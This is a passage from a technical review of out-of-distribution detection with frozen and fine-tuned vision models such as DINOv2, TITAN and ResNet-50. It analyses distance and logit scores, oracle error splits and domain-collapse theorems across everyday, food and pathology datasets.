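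AUROC on the new class would fall as the number of directions grows, from 76% with 32 directions to about 59% with 384, the number of features in the smallest DINOv2.

Squared distance can also rank a new class as more familiar than the known ones. If the new class had the same mean as the ID images but 10% less variance in every direction, AUROC would be about 30%, close to the odd Mahalanobis result on colon tissue.

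The toy example shows that AUROC can be as low as 60% or 70% even when features separate the classes almost perfectly. Real features may be arranged differently, but determining whether their class information is missing or outweighed requires a different kind of measurement.

### Splitting a detector's error in two

Li and colleagues devised such a measurement. They used four networks trained with class labels on ImageNet-1K: two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs), the design DINOv2 also uses. The OOD images came from iNaturalist, Textures and ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images whose classes don't overlap with those in ImageNet-1K.

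The "oracle" is a linear classifier trained on ID and OOD features, separately for each network and OOD set, and tested on other images from the same sets. Because a real detector has no OOD examples to train on, the oracle's AUROC serves as a proxy for the best that any score could achieve with those features. The gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% counts as error from indistinguishable features.

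Next, they estimated how much of the Mahalanobis score's error came from irrelevant directions. They pooled the ID and OOD features and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC, and recomputed the score. They counted the improvement as error from irrelevant features. In a hypothetical example, if the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 70%, the selected directions 85% and the oracle 92%, then 15 points of error would come from irrelevant features, 8 from indistinguishable ones and 7 from other causes.

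Selecting directions raised the real AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two ViTs, it closed nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. But the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets from ID images, so some information seemed to be missing.

The same procedure would work on the toy features. In an equal mix of ID and new-class images, the informative direction has a variance of 3.25 and every other direction has 1, so PCA would rank the informative direction first. Keeping 32 directions would raise AUROC from 67% to 76%. PCA on the ID images alone would not identify the informative direction, because all directions vary equally in those images.

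Li and colleagues' claim that no feature-based method can avoid the oracle's error is too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one cannot. Their estimate for irrelevant features is also rough. PCA keeps the directions with large variance, which need not be the ones that best separate ID from OOD images, so a better selection might gain more than 10 points.

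Comparing two scores on one network gives simpler evidence that the choice of score matters. In the OpenOOD v1.5 results of Zhang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a near-OOD AUROC of 76.0% with MSP but only 55.4% with the Mahalanobis score. MSP depends on the image only through the features, so the features must contain the information MSP uses, and other information evidently outweighs it in the Mahalanobis score.

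The weighting of directions seems to be part of the reason. Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score from a ResNet-50's ImageNet features and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. At each step, the matrix described the ID features less accurately, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. Dividing by the variance gives great weight to directions in which ID images barely vary, and many of those directions apparently had little to do with the new classes.

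### Why the useful directions do not transfer

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the error from irrelevant directions in the smaller ViT by finding the relevant directions once and keeping only those. The 32 directions that PCA found from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD images improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection much worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

In the toy case, for example, a detector restricted to the 20 directions in which the new domain differs would detect that domain even better than before. Its AUROC on the new class, which differs in another direction, would be 50%.

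Some scores are meant to discount irrelevant directions using only ID data. Li and colleagues tested two of them, Relative Mahalanobis (a variant of the Mahalanobis score) and ViM (which combines features with logits). Both helped the ResNets somewhat, but they gave the ViTs little or no benefit and sometimes lowered the ViTs' AUROC.

Training on a few unknown classes has a similar limit. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus a third "unknown" class made of cups and skyscrapers. The network then correctly classified bottles and cans as unknown but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

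Which differences matter also depends on what the user wants to detect. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracked how common each breed is would rate almost any dog as more unusual than any cat, because each dog breed is rarer. Somebody looking for other species would want the model to ignore breed, while a breeder might care only about breed. Both users have the same images, so the images alone cannot determine which differences the model should use.

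Class labels give some hint of which directions will distinguish a new class, because it may well differ from the known classes along some of the directions that separate them from each other. The hint can also be misleading, as when the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs close to cats.

### The oracle test on self-supervised features

All four networks in the error split were trained on ImageNet labels, so their results are weak evidence about DINOv2. But Li and colleagues also ran the oracle test on a wider range of twelve models, including several versions of CLIP, two versions of DINOv2, and two ViTs trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on ImageNet images without labels.

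If self-supervised features had no structure that separates classes, the oracle would have an AUROC of about 50% on ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues report an error of just over 5% for the largest DINOv2, ViT-G/14, which puts the oracle near 95%, so the features do contain class information. They present the result as bad news because even a huge model leaves some new classes indistinguishable, and the error shrinks very slowly as models grow.

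Even for the largest DINOv2, the best of six ordinary scores remained well below the oracle, and using OOD images to select directions recovered much of the difference. So this model has both problems, missing and outweighed class information, but its features contain most of the information about these new classes.

A comparison of networks trained on the same images with and without labels supports the same conclusion. With MSP, a ResNet-50 trained with labels accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, and one trained with DINO accepted 80.4%. The order was reversed for the small ViT, which accepted 79.7% when trained with labels and 76.1% when trained with DINO. The largest DINOv2 accepted 56.2%. MSP requires a classifier trained with labels, so these detectors are not label-free, but they worked about as well with DINO features as with supervised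 ones.

ImageNet-OOD consists of everyday categories, so the specialised datasets on which frozen DINOv2 did badly need a separate check. The linear probe's 92.8% accuracy on food is nearly such a check. Naming a dish correctly also identifies it as known or unknown, so the probe could separate known from unknown dishes at least 92.8% of the time. Unlike a detector, the probe has learned from examples of every dish, but its accuracy leaves little doubt that the class information for food is outweighed rather than missing.

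It is still unclear whether class information is missing or outweighed for colon and kidney tissue. The kNN result on colon shows that the features hold some relevant information. A hospital with labelled slides could measure how much by training an oracle on frozen features of known and withheld tissue types, which would take very little computation.

### New classes in everyday photographs

Frozen foundation models detect new classes without an oracle in several tests. Zhang and colleagues ran one of the first for OpenOOD v1.5 in 2023, applying DINOv2 with a linear probe to the ImageNet benchmark. They called their work on foundation models an initial inspection. For comparison, an ordinary ResNet-50 without special training reached an AUROC of at most 78.2% on the near-OOD sets, and adding AugMix, a data augmentation method, raised the best result to 82.2%.

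Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, report more recent figures for DINOv2 on the same benchmark. Their method is of interest here because it tries to pick out relevant directions using only ID data. It has three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the ID features, re-expresses each feature vector through 7,680 units, of which only 128 may be active for any one image.
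2. For each known class, the detector finds the 15% of units that are most active on average and records their typical pattern.
3. For a new image, the detector compares the activity of those units with the pattern of the class that the classifier chose.

Oh and colleagues found that OOD images tend to activate the right units for the chosen class, but more weakly and more evenly than ID images do.

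With the base-size DINOv2, the method had an AUROC of 83.2% on near-OOD sets and 95.2% on far-OOD sets. Of the two near-OOD sets, AUROC was 89.6% on NINCO and 76.8% on SSB-hard. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the method also accepted 80% of SSB-hard images. It uses ImageNet labels for both the class patterns and the classifier.

The gain seems to come mostly from DINOv2 rather than from the selection of units. On a ViT of similar size trained with ImageNet labels, the method and the ordinary Mahalanobis score both had a near-OOD AUROC of 79.0%. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that little can be learned from ID data alone about which directions will matter. Oh and colleagues did not report other scores for DINOv2, so how much the method contributed there is uncertain.

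*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a label-free result. Its ImageNet tests take their OOD images from other datasets, but it also includes a test whose OOD classes come from the same dataset as the ID classes. The ID set in that test is 1,000 random classes from OpenImages, a large collection of everyday photographs. One OOD set contains another 1,000 random classes, and a harder one contains classes from the same broader categories as the ID classes.

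The table gives AUROC, with FPR@95 in brackets, both in percent:

| Features and score | Random new classes | Closely related new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2, kNN | 97.3 (8.2) | 96.4 (17.2) |
| Frozen DINOv2, MSP | 94.0 (31.4) | 87.0 (54.3) |
| Frozen DINOv2, energy | 88.2 (50.2) | 83.2 (64.1) |
| ImageNet-trained network, kNN | 96.6 (15.0) | 94.0 (33.2) |

The kNN score needs no class labels, so this result clearly shows that self-supervised features can detect new classes. The energy score, which comes from a classifier trained with labels on the same features, did 13 points worse on the related classes because the logits kept less of the useful information than the distances between images did.

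The result is less impressive than it looks, because a network trained on ImageNet with labels was only slightly behind in AUROC. This suggests that the classes are fairly easy to separate with any good general features. The paper's other results also fit poorly with those of Oh and colleagues. Its average FPR@95 on NINCO and another hard set is 8.9% for base-size DINOv2 with kNN, whereas Oh and colleagues measured 44.7% on NINCO with the same size of model. A different score or threshold convention could explain some of the difference, but the gap is large. It is also strange that the "challenging" sets were so much easier than the four standard ones, where the average was 29.3%.

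### New diseases on tissue slides

Pathology is a harder test, because a new disease may look much like a known one. Kahya and colleagues tested two image-and-text models, TITAN and CONCH. TITAN produces one feature vector for a whole slide, while CONCH produces one for each small patch. For each known disease, their detector averages a vector computed from the disease's name and a vector from a single example slide. It treats a slide as unfamiliar if the slide is not similar enough to any of these averages.

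In their main experiment, the known classes were the two most common subtypes of non-small-cell lung cancer. The near-OOD slides showed breast, colon and pancreatic cancers that form gland-like structures, as one of the lung cancers does. Whether a different organ counts as a different domain depends on how "domain" is defined, but all of these slides had the same type of stain.

| Known diseases | Unknown slides | AUROC with TITAN (%) | AUROC with CONCH (%) |
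|---|---|---|---|
| Two lung cancers | Similar cancers of other organs | 95–99 | 81–96 |
| Two lung cancers | Non-cancerous lung findings | 97–98 | not reported |
| Two lung cancers | Rare lung cancers | 87 | not reported |
| Seven rare brain tumours | 118 other brain tumour types | 93 | 75 |

Some of the slides came from different collections than the known ones, so a detector could have used differences in preparation to tell them apart. This applies to all the lung tests in the second and third rows. It is less of a concern for the brain tumours, which all came from one collection, and for three of the tests on other organs, where TITAN still had AUROCs of 95.1%, 96.6% and 98.7%. The brain tumour result is the best evidence that frozen features can reveal new classes within a narrow domain. The choice of features matters a lot, because the same procedure did far worse with patches than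 with whole slides. Kahya and colleagues suggest that patches lack the surrounding tissue needed to see subtle differences.

The detector's only labels were the disease names and one labelled slide for each disease. Using ten slides per brain tumour raised AUROC only from 92.6% to 93.8%. But pretraining covered pathology extensively, and medical reports often name the disease. Such text can supply much of the information that class labels would, as with CLIPN on cars and food.

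Text may also help to pick out relevant directions. A disease's name contains no information about a slide's colour or scanner, so a reference built from it should emphasise the features pathologists write about. That would explain why text-only references did badly when ID and OOD slides differed in other ways. When the ID slides had one type of stain and the OOD slides were ordinary slides with another, text-only references had an AUROC of between 15% and 79% with TITAN. References built from a single example slide had an AUROC above 99.9%.

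The 40 competing detectors did worse with the same features. For example, on pancreatic cancer the energy score had an AUROC of 80.4% and the Mahalanobis score 91.1%, against 96.6% for the combined references. The scores are only part of the reason. The other detectors first passed the features through a ResNet-18 trained to tell the two lung cancers apart, and that training may have discarded information about other diseases. Either way, TITAN's features contained more information than those detectors could use.

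### What pretraining has to cover

TITAN was trained on many kinds of tissue, and DINOv2 on images of many everyday objects. Li and colleagues found a more direct indication that such coverage matters when they compared 54 models on ImageNet-OOD using MSP. Among weaker models, AUROC rose steadily with accuracy on the known classes. Among models with an accuracy of about 75% or more, AUROC depended much more on the pretraining data. The best ViTs and ConvNeXts, a type of convolutional network, were trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K, and their AUROC was much higher than that of other models with almost the same accuracy.

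ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already seen the classes that were supposed to be new. Because ImageNet-21K has both images and labels, the comparison can't show which made the difference. SSB-hard also comes from ImageNet-21K, so a good score on it may show only that these models can detect OOD classes they have already seen.

For many users, that is good enough. A hospital's classifier may be trained on six tissue types while its foundation model was pretrained on hundreds, and the hospital wants a warning about any of the others. But no current pretraining set can contain a disease that first appears next year. The tests on rare cancers do not cover this case, since the pathology models may have been pretrained on similar slides or on reports about them.

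Put side by side with the earlier results on specialised datasets, the cases do not support a simple rule:

| New classes | Frozen model and score | Labels used by the detector | Similar images in pretraining? | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related OpenImages classes | DINOv2 (base), kNN | none | very likely | 96.4 |
| Brain tumour types | TITAN, combined references | names, one slide per class | yes | 92.6 |
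| ImageNet near-OOD sets | DINOv2 (base), class patterns | all ID labels | very likely | 83.2 |
| Withheld colon tissue | DINOv2 (small), kNN | none | probably not | 73.0 |
| Withheld dishes | DINOv2 (small), Mahalanobis | all ID labels | yes | 58.9 |

DINOv2's pretraining covered the dishes and its features distinguish them, but the distance score makes little use of that information, so coverage alone is not enough. Coverage is also not strictly necessary, since the kNN score did better on colon tissue than the Mahalanobis score did on food.

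Labels do not explain the order either, since the best result used no labels and the worst used all of them. Labels seem to matter less than how much of the distance between images comes from differences between classes. That share is more likely to be large when the classes are varied, as in OpenImages, or when the pretraining text describes the differences that define the classes, as in pathology. However, the rows differ in several respects at once, so an experiment that varied only the pretraining data on a fixed set of classes would be much more convincing.

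*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* also notes that DINOv2 represents some ImageNet categories poorly, and suggests that the model's pretraining images may have included too few examples of them. Coverage may therefore vary by class, even within a domain that a model generally represents well.

### Whether newer models change the picture

A moderate improvement in the features can turn a poor detector into a good one, even if nobody knows which direction matters. In the toy case, suppose a better network places the new class 6 units from the ID images instead of 3. Because the score squares this displacement, the new class's average score rises by 36 instead of 9, and the plain squared distance reaches an AUROC of about 94%.

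This may be why Barkley and colleagues' label-free detector improved with larger versions of DINOv3. It reached an AUROC of 94.3% on the CIFAR datasets, while Du and colleagues' small label-free network reached about 55% on the same pair when their classifier had seen no examples of the new classes. The claim that self-supervised features can't be used to detect new classes therefore no longer holds for classes as different as those in CIFAR.

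The CIFAR result is weak evidence about closely related classes, such as dishes or tissue types. Li and colleagues found that the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell only slowly from small models to the largest DINOv2, and that ordinary scores performed well below the oracle throughout. If DINOv3 continues that trend, it will miss fewer new classes than DINOv2, but distance scores will still leave some of its information unused. Testing the same frozen model on withheld tissue types with both kNN and an oracle would show how much of each problem remains.

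## Why a classifier trained on one domain can miss other domains

Fine-tuning on the known classes can reverse the pattern seen in frozen DINOv2. A classifier trained only on colon tissue often gets better at detecting new tissue types, but it may accept handwritten digits as colon tissue, an error the frozen model almost never makes. Yang and colleagues use information theory to explain this in *Domain Feature Collapse* (December 2025), arguing that training on a single domain removes information about the domain from the features. Their *Beyond the Class Subspace* (March 2026) describes a similar loss in geometric terms and calls it domain-sensitivity collapse.

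Both explanations start from the observation that if every training image shows tissue, knowing that an image shows tissue never helps a classifier tell the types apart.

### A linear example

An appendix to *Beyond the Class Subspace* illustrates the idea with a linear model, which a numerical version makes easier to follow. Suppose each image consists of two numbers. The first, c, is 1 for one tissue type and −1 for the other. The second, d, measures the domain and is 0 for every training image. The network computes a single feature and multiplies it by a weight w to get its output:

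z = ac + bd

Training chooses a, b and w to minimise

log(1 + exp(−c·w·z)) + (λ/2)(w² + a² + b²)

The first term penalises wrong answers. The second is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Because d is always 0 in training, b has no effect on the answers there, and any nonzero b adds to the penalty, so its best value is 0. With λ = 0.1, the best values of a and w are both about 1.48.

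An ordinary patch of the first type then has the feature 1.48. An image with c = 1 and d = 50 has the feature 1.48 × 1 + 0 × 50, which is also 1.48. The shift of 50 units doesn't change the feature, so no score computed from z can recover it.

The example depends on weight decay, because nothing else in training changes b. Without it, if b started at 0.1, it would stay there, and the shifted image would have a feature of 6.48, which is easy to detect. When the domain is constant, nothing in training preserves the network's sensitivity to d, but something, in this case weight decay, still has to remove it.

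Weight decay is also less thorough in a deep network because the same weights can serve several purposes. Edge detectors that help recognise cells will also respond to the strokes of a digit, and shrinking their weights would reduce accuracy on tissue.

### The domain-feature-collapse theorem

Yang and colleagues generalise the argument to any network that meets six conditions:

1. The features z are a fixed function of the image, with no randomness.
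2. The image consists of domain features x_d and class features x_y, which are independent.
3. The class features alone determine the class of every training image.
4. All training images come from one domain, so x_d says nothing about the class.
5. The learned features keep everything in the image that helps to predict the class.
6. Among all features that do so, training finds those with the lowest information-bottleneck loss, which are the most compressed.

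The conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0, meaning that the features contain no information about the domain features.

The proof compares three kinds of features. Features that depend only on x_d can't predict the class, so they violate the fifth condition. Features that depend on both parts can predict it, but they use extra bits to record x_d. Features that depend only on x_y predict the class equally well with fewer bits, so they have the lowest loss.

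The sixth condition is the same full compression that real networks do not seem to achieve. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives further evidence against it, finding that two-layer networks trained with supervision can learn features unrelated to the label alongside the predictive ones.

A more basic problem is that mutual information depends on the set of images over which it is computed. The loss in the theorem covers only training images. If x_d is constant among them, I(x_d; z) is zero for every network, because no variable can carry information about a constant. This is true even for frozen DINOv2, which detects other domains almost perfectly. The appendix excludes variables with zero entropy, but the domain label has zero entropy when the training set contains only one domain.

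Alternatively, x_d might vary a little within the domain, for example with the shade of the stain. The theorem then implies that a fully compressed network ignores the shade, but it doesn't determine how the network responds to a digit. In the linear example, b = 0 and b = 0.1 give identical features on all training images and so the same mutual information, but only the network with b = 0.1 can detect the shift.

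Conclusions about detection require measuring mutual information over a mixture of ID and OOD images, but training doesn't minimise any loss on that mixture. The theorem therefore explains why domain information doesn't help a network during training, but it doesn't prove that the network will be insensitive to new domains.

### The class subspace

Geometrically, the average features of six tissue types are six points, which vary along at most five directions, just as three points always lie in a plane. In general, the average features of C classes vary along at most C − 1 directions.

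The total variance of the features is the sum of the variance between the class averages and the variance within classes. If training removes nearly all the variance within classes, the features vary almost entirely along the few directions between class averages. This loss of variance is part of neural collapse, in which the features of each class converge on a single point. Yang and colleagues call the directions with the most variance the class subspace. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a collapsed network trained on six classes would mainly use five directions and leave the other 2,043 almost unused.

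They measure the concentration of variance by the effective rank:

r = exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of the total variance along the j-th principal direction. If five directions each have a fifth of the variance, the effective rank is 5. If there are only two directions and one has 90% of the variance, the effective rank is about 1.4.

For the fine-tuned ResNet-50, the values were:

| Dataset | Known classes | Training images | Effective rank | Variance within classes (%) |
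|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6 | 46,650 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| Fashion | 7 | 31,500 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Food | 67 | 50,250 | 65.3 | 2.0 |
| Tissue | 5 | 108,060 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Yoga | 4 | 2,307 | 4.5 | 65.1 |
| EuroSAT | 7 | 14,625 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Garbage | 6 | 2,310 | 79.0 | 77.2 |
| Rock | 5 | 1,245 | 307.9 | 89.5 |

In six datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, which Yang and colleagues regard as severe collapse. The rock and garbage datasets are the exceptions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the visual variety within their classes, but dataset size is another possible explanation. The three datasets with the most variance within classes are also by far the smallest. All networks trained for 300 passes through the data in batches of 256, so the rock network received about 1,500 updates and the kidney tissue network about 127,000. The rock network may not have trained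 long enough to collapse.

### From collapse to failed detection

A low effective rank does not by itself prevent detection. Yang and colleagues need two further conditions. Inside the class subspace, OOD features must lie close to ID features, to within ε. Outside it, both must have little energy, meaning that their average squared length there is at most τ². Their theorem then limits how far the kNN scores of ID and OOD images can differ:

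W₁(ID scores, OOD scores) ≤ ε + 4τ²

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to move, on average, to match the other.

The inequality can fail as printed. Suppose that all patches of a tissue type have identical features, and that every digit lies 0.1 away from a class average, in a direction outside the class subspace. The kNN score is 0 for every patch and 0.1 for every digit, so W₁ is 0.1. But with ε = 0 and τ = 0.1, the bound is only 0.04. The proof mistakenly switches from distances to squared distances. A bound proportional to τ would allow for this case.

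Even a corrected bound would not show that detection fails. In the same example, a threshold of 0.05 separates patches from digits perfectly, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not the size of the gap between them. Collapse also shrinks the scores of ID images, which makes a small deviation easier to detect. On colon tissue, a typical patch was about 0.08 from the average of its class, compared with 0.88 from the average of all patches.

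The argument about the Mahalanobis score has a similar gap. Dividing by a tiny ID variance greatly magnifies deviations in unused directions. Yang and colleagues reply that the constant added to the variances limits this effect, but how much it does so depends on the constant's size. If the ID variance is close to zero, a deviation of 0.1 adds about 100 to the score when the constant is 0.0001, but only about 0.01 when it is 1.

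The argument is stronger for logits because, in a collapsed network, the last layer's weights line up with the class averages and so also lie in the class subspace. Feature components outside that subspace then have almost no effect on the logits. A digit could have very unusual features and still produce ordinary logits. MSP and energy would then miss it, while a distance score might not.

Yang and colleagues present their bounds as a diagnostic, and they do not claim that no score could recover the signal.

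### Results by score and dataset

Yang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned networks on the same out-of-domain images as frozen DINOv2. The table gives FPR@95 in percent, with the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD images:

| Dataset | ResNet-50, MSP | ResNet-50, energy | ResNet-50, kNN | ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | DINOv2, MSP | DINOv2, kNN | DINOv2, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 53.0 | 70.7 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
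| Tissue | 76.7 | 79.2 | 31.5 | 3.7 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| EuroSAT | 49.8 | 50.1 | 31.4 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 22.5 | 4.3 |
| Fashion | 19.7 | 15.8 | 14.9 | 6.3 | 52.2 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| Food | 63.7 | 62.9 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 48.7 | 37.3 |
| Rock | 71.3 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 | 83.0 | 71.6 | 59.8 |
| Yoga | 34.8 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 30.2 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| Garbage | 34.7 | 35.0 | 31.8 | 14.5 | 58.9 | 49.3 | 29.4 |
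| Average of rows | 50.5 | 52.3 | 35.0 | 22.5 | 53.3 | 31.9 | 22.9 |

(The published average for ResNet-50 with Mahalanobis is 25.6%, somewhat higher than the rows imply.)

The failure is real, as frozen DINOv2 with the Mahalanobis score averaged 1.1% on the same images. On satellite images, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 with MSP did slightly better on withheld classes than on other domains, although a digit looks nothing like a satellite image.

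Detection performance depends heavily on the type of score. On kidney tissue, the ResNet-50 had an FPR@95 of 76.7% with MSP but only 3.7% with Mahalanobis. Its features therefore contained nearly all the information needed to recognise other domains, while its logits, or at least the scores computed from them, did not. This result matches what the argument about logits predicts and contradicts the claim that single-domain training inevitably removes domain information from the features.

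The formula used to compute a score can matter just as much. Both papers also tested a ResNet-50 trained with labels and contrastive learning. They probably used the same network, because their kNN results nearly match on most datasets, including colon tissue, where FPR@95 was 21.8% and 22.0%. But the Mahalanobis score's FPR@95 on colon tissue was 57.1% in *Domain Feature Collapse* and 4.1% in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, so the papers apparently computed that score differently. The later version did worse on food, however, where FPR@95 rose from 49.6% to 89.9%.

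### Colon tissue in detail

*Domain Feature Collapse* breaks down the ResNet-50 results on colon tissue by OOD set. Yang and colleagues report these values of FPR@95, in percent:

| OOD images | MSP | Energy | kNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 3.3 | 3.1 | 12.4 | 16.7 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 38.2 | 41.1 | 26.7 | 27.7 |
| Street numbers (SVHN) | 63.5 | 77.4 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
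| Scenes (Places365) | 36.9 | 75.5 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.8 | 89.1 | 11.9 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9 | 92.1 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72.4 | 89.3 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Textures | 96.1 | 98.5 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

MSP has an FPR@95 of 38.2% on handwritten digits. The paper's abstract gives 53% for digits, but that is MSP's average over all eight sets.

The classifier is much less confident on X-rays than on tissue, but about as confident on textures as on tissue. The network therefore still responds to the domain. If it didn't, every row would be near 95%, the value for a useless score. But a new domain doesn't always lower the classifier's confidence, because nothing in training requires that.

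Yang and colleagues stress that the failure also affects nearby domains, which a hospital is more likely to encounter. Their example is ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the logits and had an FPR@95 of 41.0% on chest X-rays. But MSP and energy did better on X-rays than on any other set, so nearness does not explain why ReAct did poorly on them.

The results also depend on which tissue types are withheld. With Mahalanobis, the average over the eight sets varied by about 14 points either way across the five splits, which is more than the average itself.

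### Fine-tuning DINOv2

The ResNet-50 started from ImageNet weights, so its features may have been poor to begin with, but DINOv2's features detected other domains almost perfectly before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, DINOv2's FPR@95 with the Mahalanobis score rose from 0.7% to 37.3% on food, from 1.7% to 47.6% on yoga poses and from under 0.1% to 29.4% on garbage. Yang and colleagues report that the effective rank fell during fine-tuning while FPR@95 generally rose. They had earlier described the loss of detection ability as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. RoBERTa also lost some of its ability to detect new domains after fine-tuning.

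The failure did not return on colon or kidney tissue. After fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR@95 of 0.1% on colon tissue, slightly lower than before, and 0.2% on kidney tissue. The same colon images and labels led to an FPR@95 of 12.7% with one network and 0.1% with the other. This suggests that training does not always remove domain features, contrary to Yang and colleagues' claim that the optimisation process guarantees their loss whatever the architecture or settings. The two networks were also trained with different image resolutions and optimisers, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

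With Mahalanobis, both models did better on the four datasets from a single kind of sensor or source (colon, kidney, satellite and clothing images) than on the four collections of ordinary photographs, a pattern neither paper discusses. The fine-tuned DINOv2 averaged 2.4% on the first group and 43.5% on the second. For the ResNet-50, the averages were 9.1% and 35.9%. If a constant domain were the main cause, one would expect the single-sensor datasets to do worst, because their domain features vary least. Similarity may explain part of the pattern, since most of the OOD images are ordinary photographs, which resemble pictures of food or garbage more than tissue. It can't be the whole explanation, however, because the frozen model separated these same photographs easily.

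### Does collapse predict the failures?

If collapse causes the failure, detection should work better on datasets with less collapse. Rock has by far the highest effective rank, 62 times its number of classes, yet its FPR@95 with Mahalanobis is the second-highest on the ResNet-50 and the highest on the fine-tuned DINOv2. Rock is an imperfect test because its atypical images make it hard for every detector, including the frozen model. But the other datasets do not fit the prediction well either. Colon and food are both severely collapsed, with an effective rank just below the number of classes, yet the ResNet-50 had an FPR@95 of 12.7% on one and 52.2% on the other.

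Accuracy is at least as good a guide to detection performance. The ResNet-50 was least accurate on foods and rocks, the same two datasets where it did worst with Mahalanobis detection. With eight datasets, neither pattern is strong evidence.

The measurements of energy outside the class subspace also fit poorly with the theorem, which requires this energy to be small for both ID and OOD images. Yang and colleagues found that OOD images had more of it on average than ID images in 38 of 40 splits. They count this as a confirmed prediction because it shows that the difference between domains lies outside the class subspace. But if OOD images reliably have more energy there, a detector can use that energy as its score. The two groups may still overlap too much for good detection, but the higher average shows that training has not erased the signal.

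ViM, which combines this kind of energy with the logits, averaged 26.4% for the ResNet-50, about the same as Mahalanobis. The signal is therefore useful, but much less so than the one in frozen DINOv2.

### Evidence from other research groups

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) provide an independent test, although they did not design it to test either theorem. They fine-tuned three medical classifiers, each on one kind of image. One identifies dividing cells on tissue slides, one identifies surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and one distinguishes healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans. The far-OOD images came from other medical applications or other parts of the body, such as eye surgery and heart scans.

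The table gives AUROC in percent:

| Score | Tissue slides | Surgery videos | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.9 | 32.5 | 78.5 |
| Energy | 84.5 | 34.3 | 69.7 |
| kNN | 90.2 | 37.8 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 90.9 | 51.5 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

For the surgery classifier, even the Mahalanobis score is no better than guessing with the usual features, but a version that combines several layers reaches 98.5%. The earlier layers therefore contain information about the new domain, and most of it is missing or hard to use in the final features. This is the best support for the idea that training on one domain suppresses domain information there. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Gutbrod and colleagues chose the layer weights using some OOD images, though these came from datasets not in the table.

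Light smoke in the surgery videos, for example, was hard to detect. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the network barely encodes it because it often appears away from the instruments. They expect a classifier of organs to be more sensitive to smoke.

However, training on one domain does not always suppress the signal. The brain-scan classifier was trained on only two classes and one type of scan, yet both distance scores detected images of hearts and abdomens perfectly.

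The AUROC would be 50% if the classifier's confidence were unrelated to whether an image was OOD. It was about 33% because the classifier tended to be more confident on OOD images than on ID ones. When it identified an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% on ID images and 94% on images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs. It was also very confident that images of bowel polyps contained no instrument, which is arguably correct. If so, flagging those images would be useful only if the hospital wants to know that the video shows the wrong operation.

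Across all their tests, Gutbrod and colleagues found that feature-based scores tended to do better on medical images, while logit-based scores tended to do better on ImageNet. This agrees with the geometric argument about logits. They suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which could make their feature clusters more compact.

Other evidence suggests that collapse can be helpful. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and built one part of each network to collapse more than another. At the energy-score threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the more collapsed part of one network accepted 65.1% of OOD images, compared with 87.6% for the less collapsed part. The more collapsed part accepted fewer OOD images in all three networks. Harun and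 colleagues and Yang and colleagues cite the same earlier study of neural collapse, by Haas and colleagues, for opposite conclusions.

The two accounts can be partly reconciled. ImageNet classes range from animals to vehicles, so many differences between domains are also differences between classes, and the class subspace preserves them. Tight clusters then make unfamiliar images easier to detect. When the training data covers only a narrow domain, the class subspace may contain few of the differences that distinguish a digit from a tissue patch. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that the degree of collapse is related to which scores work best, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70 across training methods.

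But diverse training classes do not guarantee good detection. The Mahalanobis score failed to flag most photographs of places as out-of-distribution when used with Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier. Neither paper by Yang and colleagues compares training on one domain with training on several while keeping the number of classes and images the same, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the single domain and how much from fine-tuning on a small set of classes.

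## How to detect both new domains and new classes

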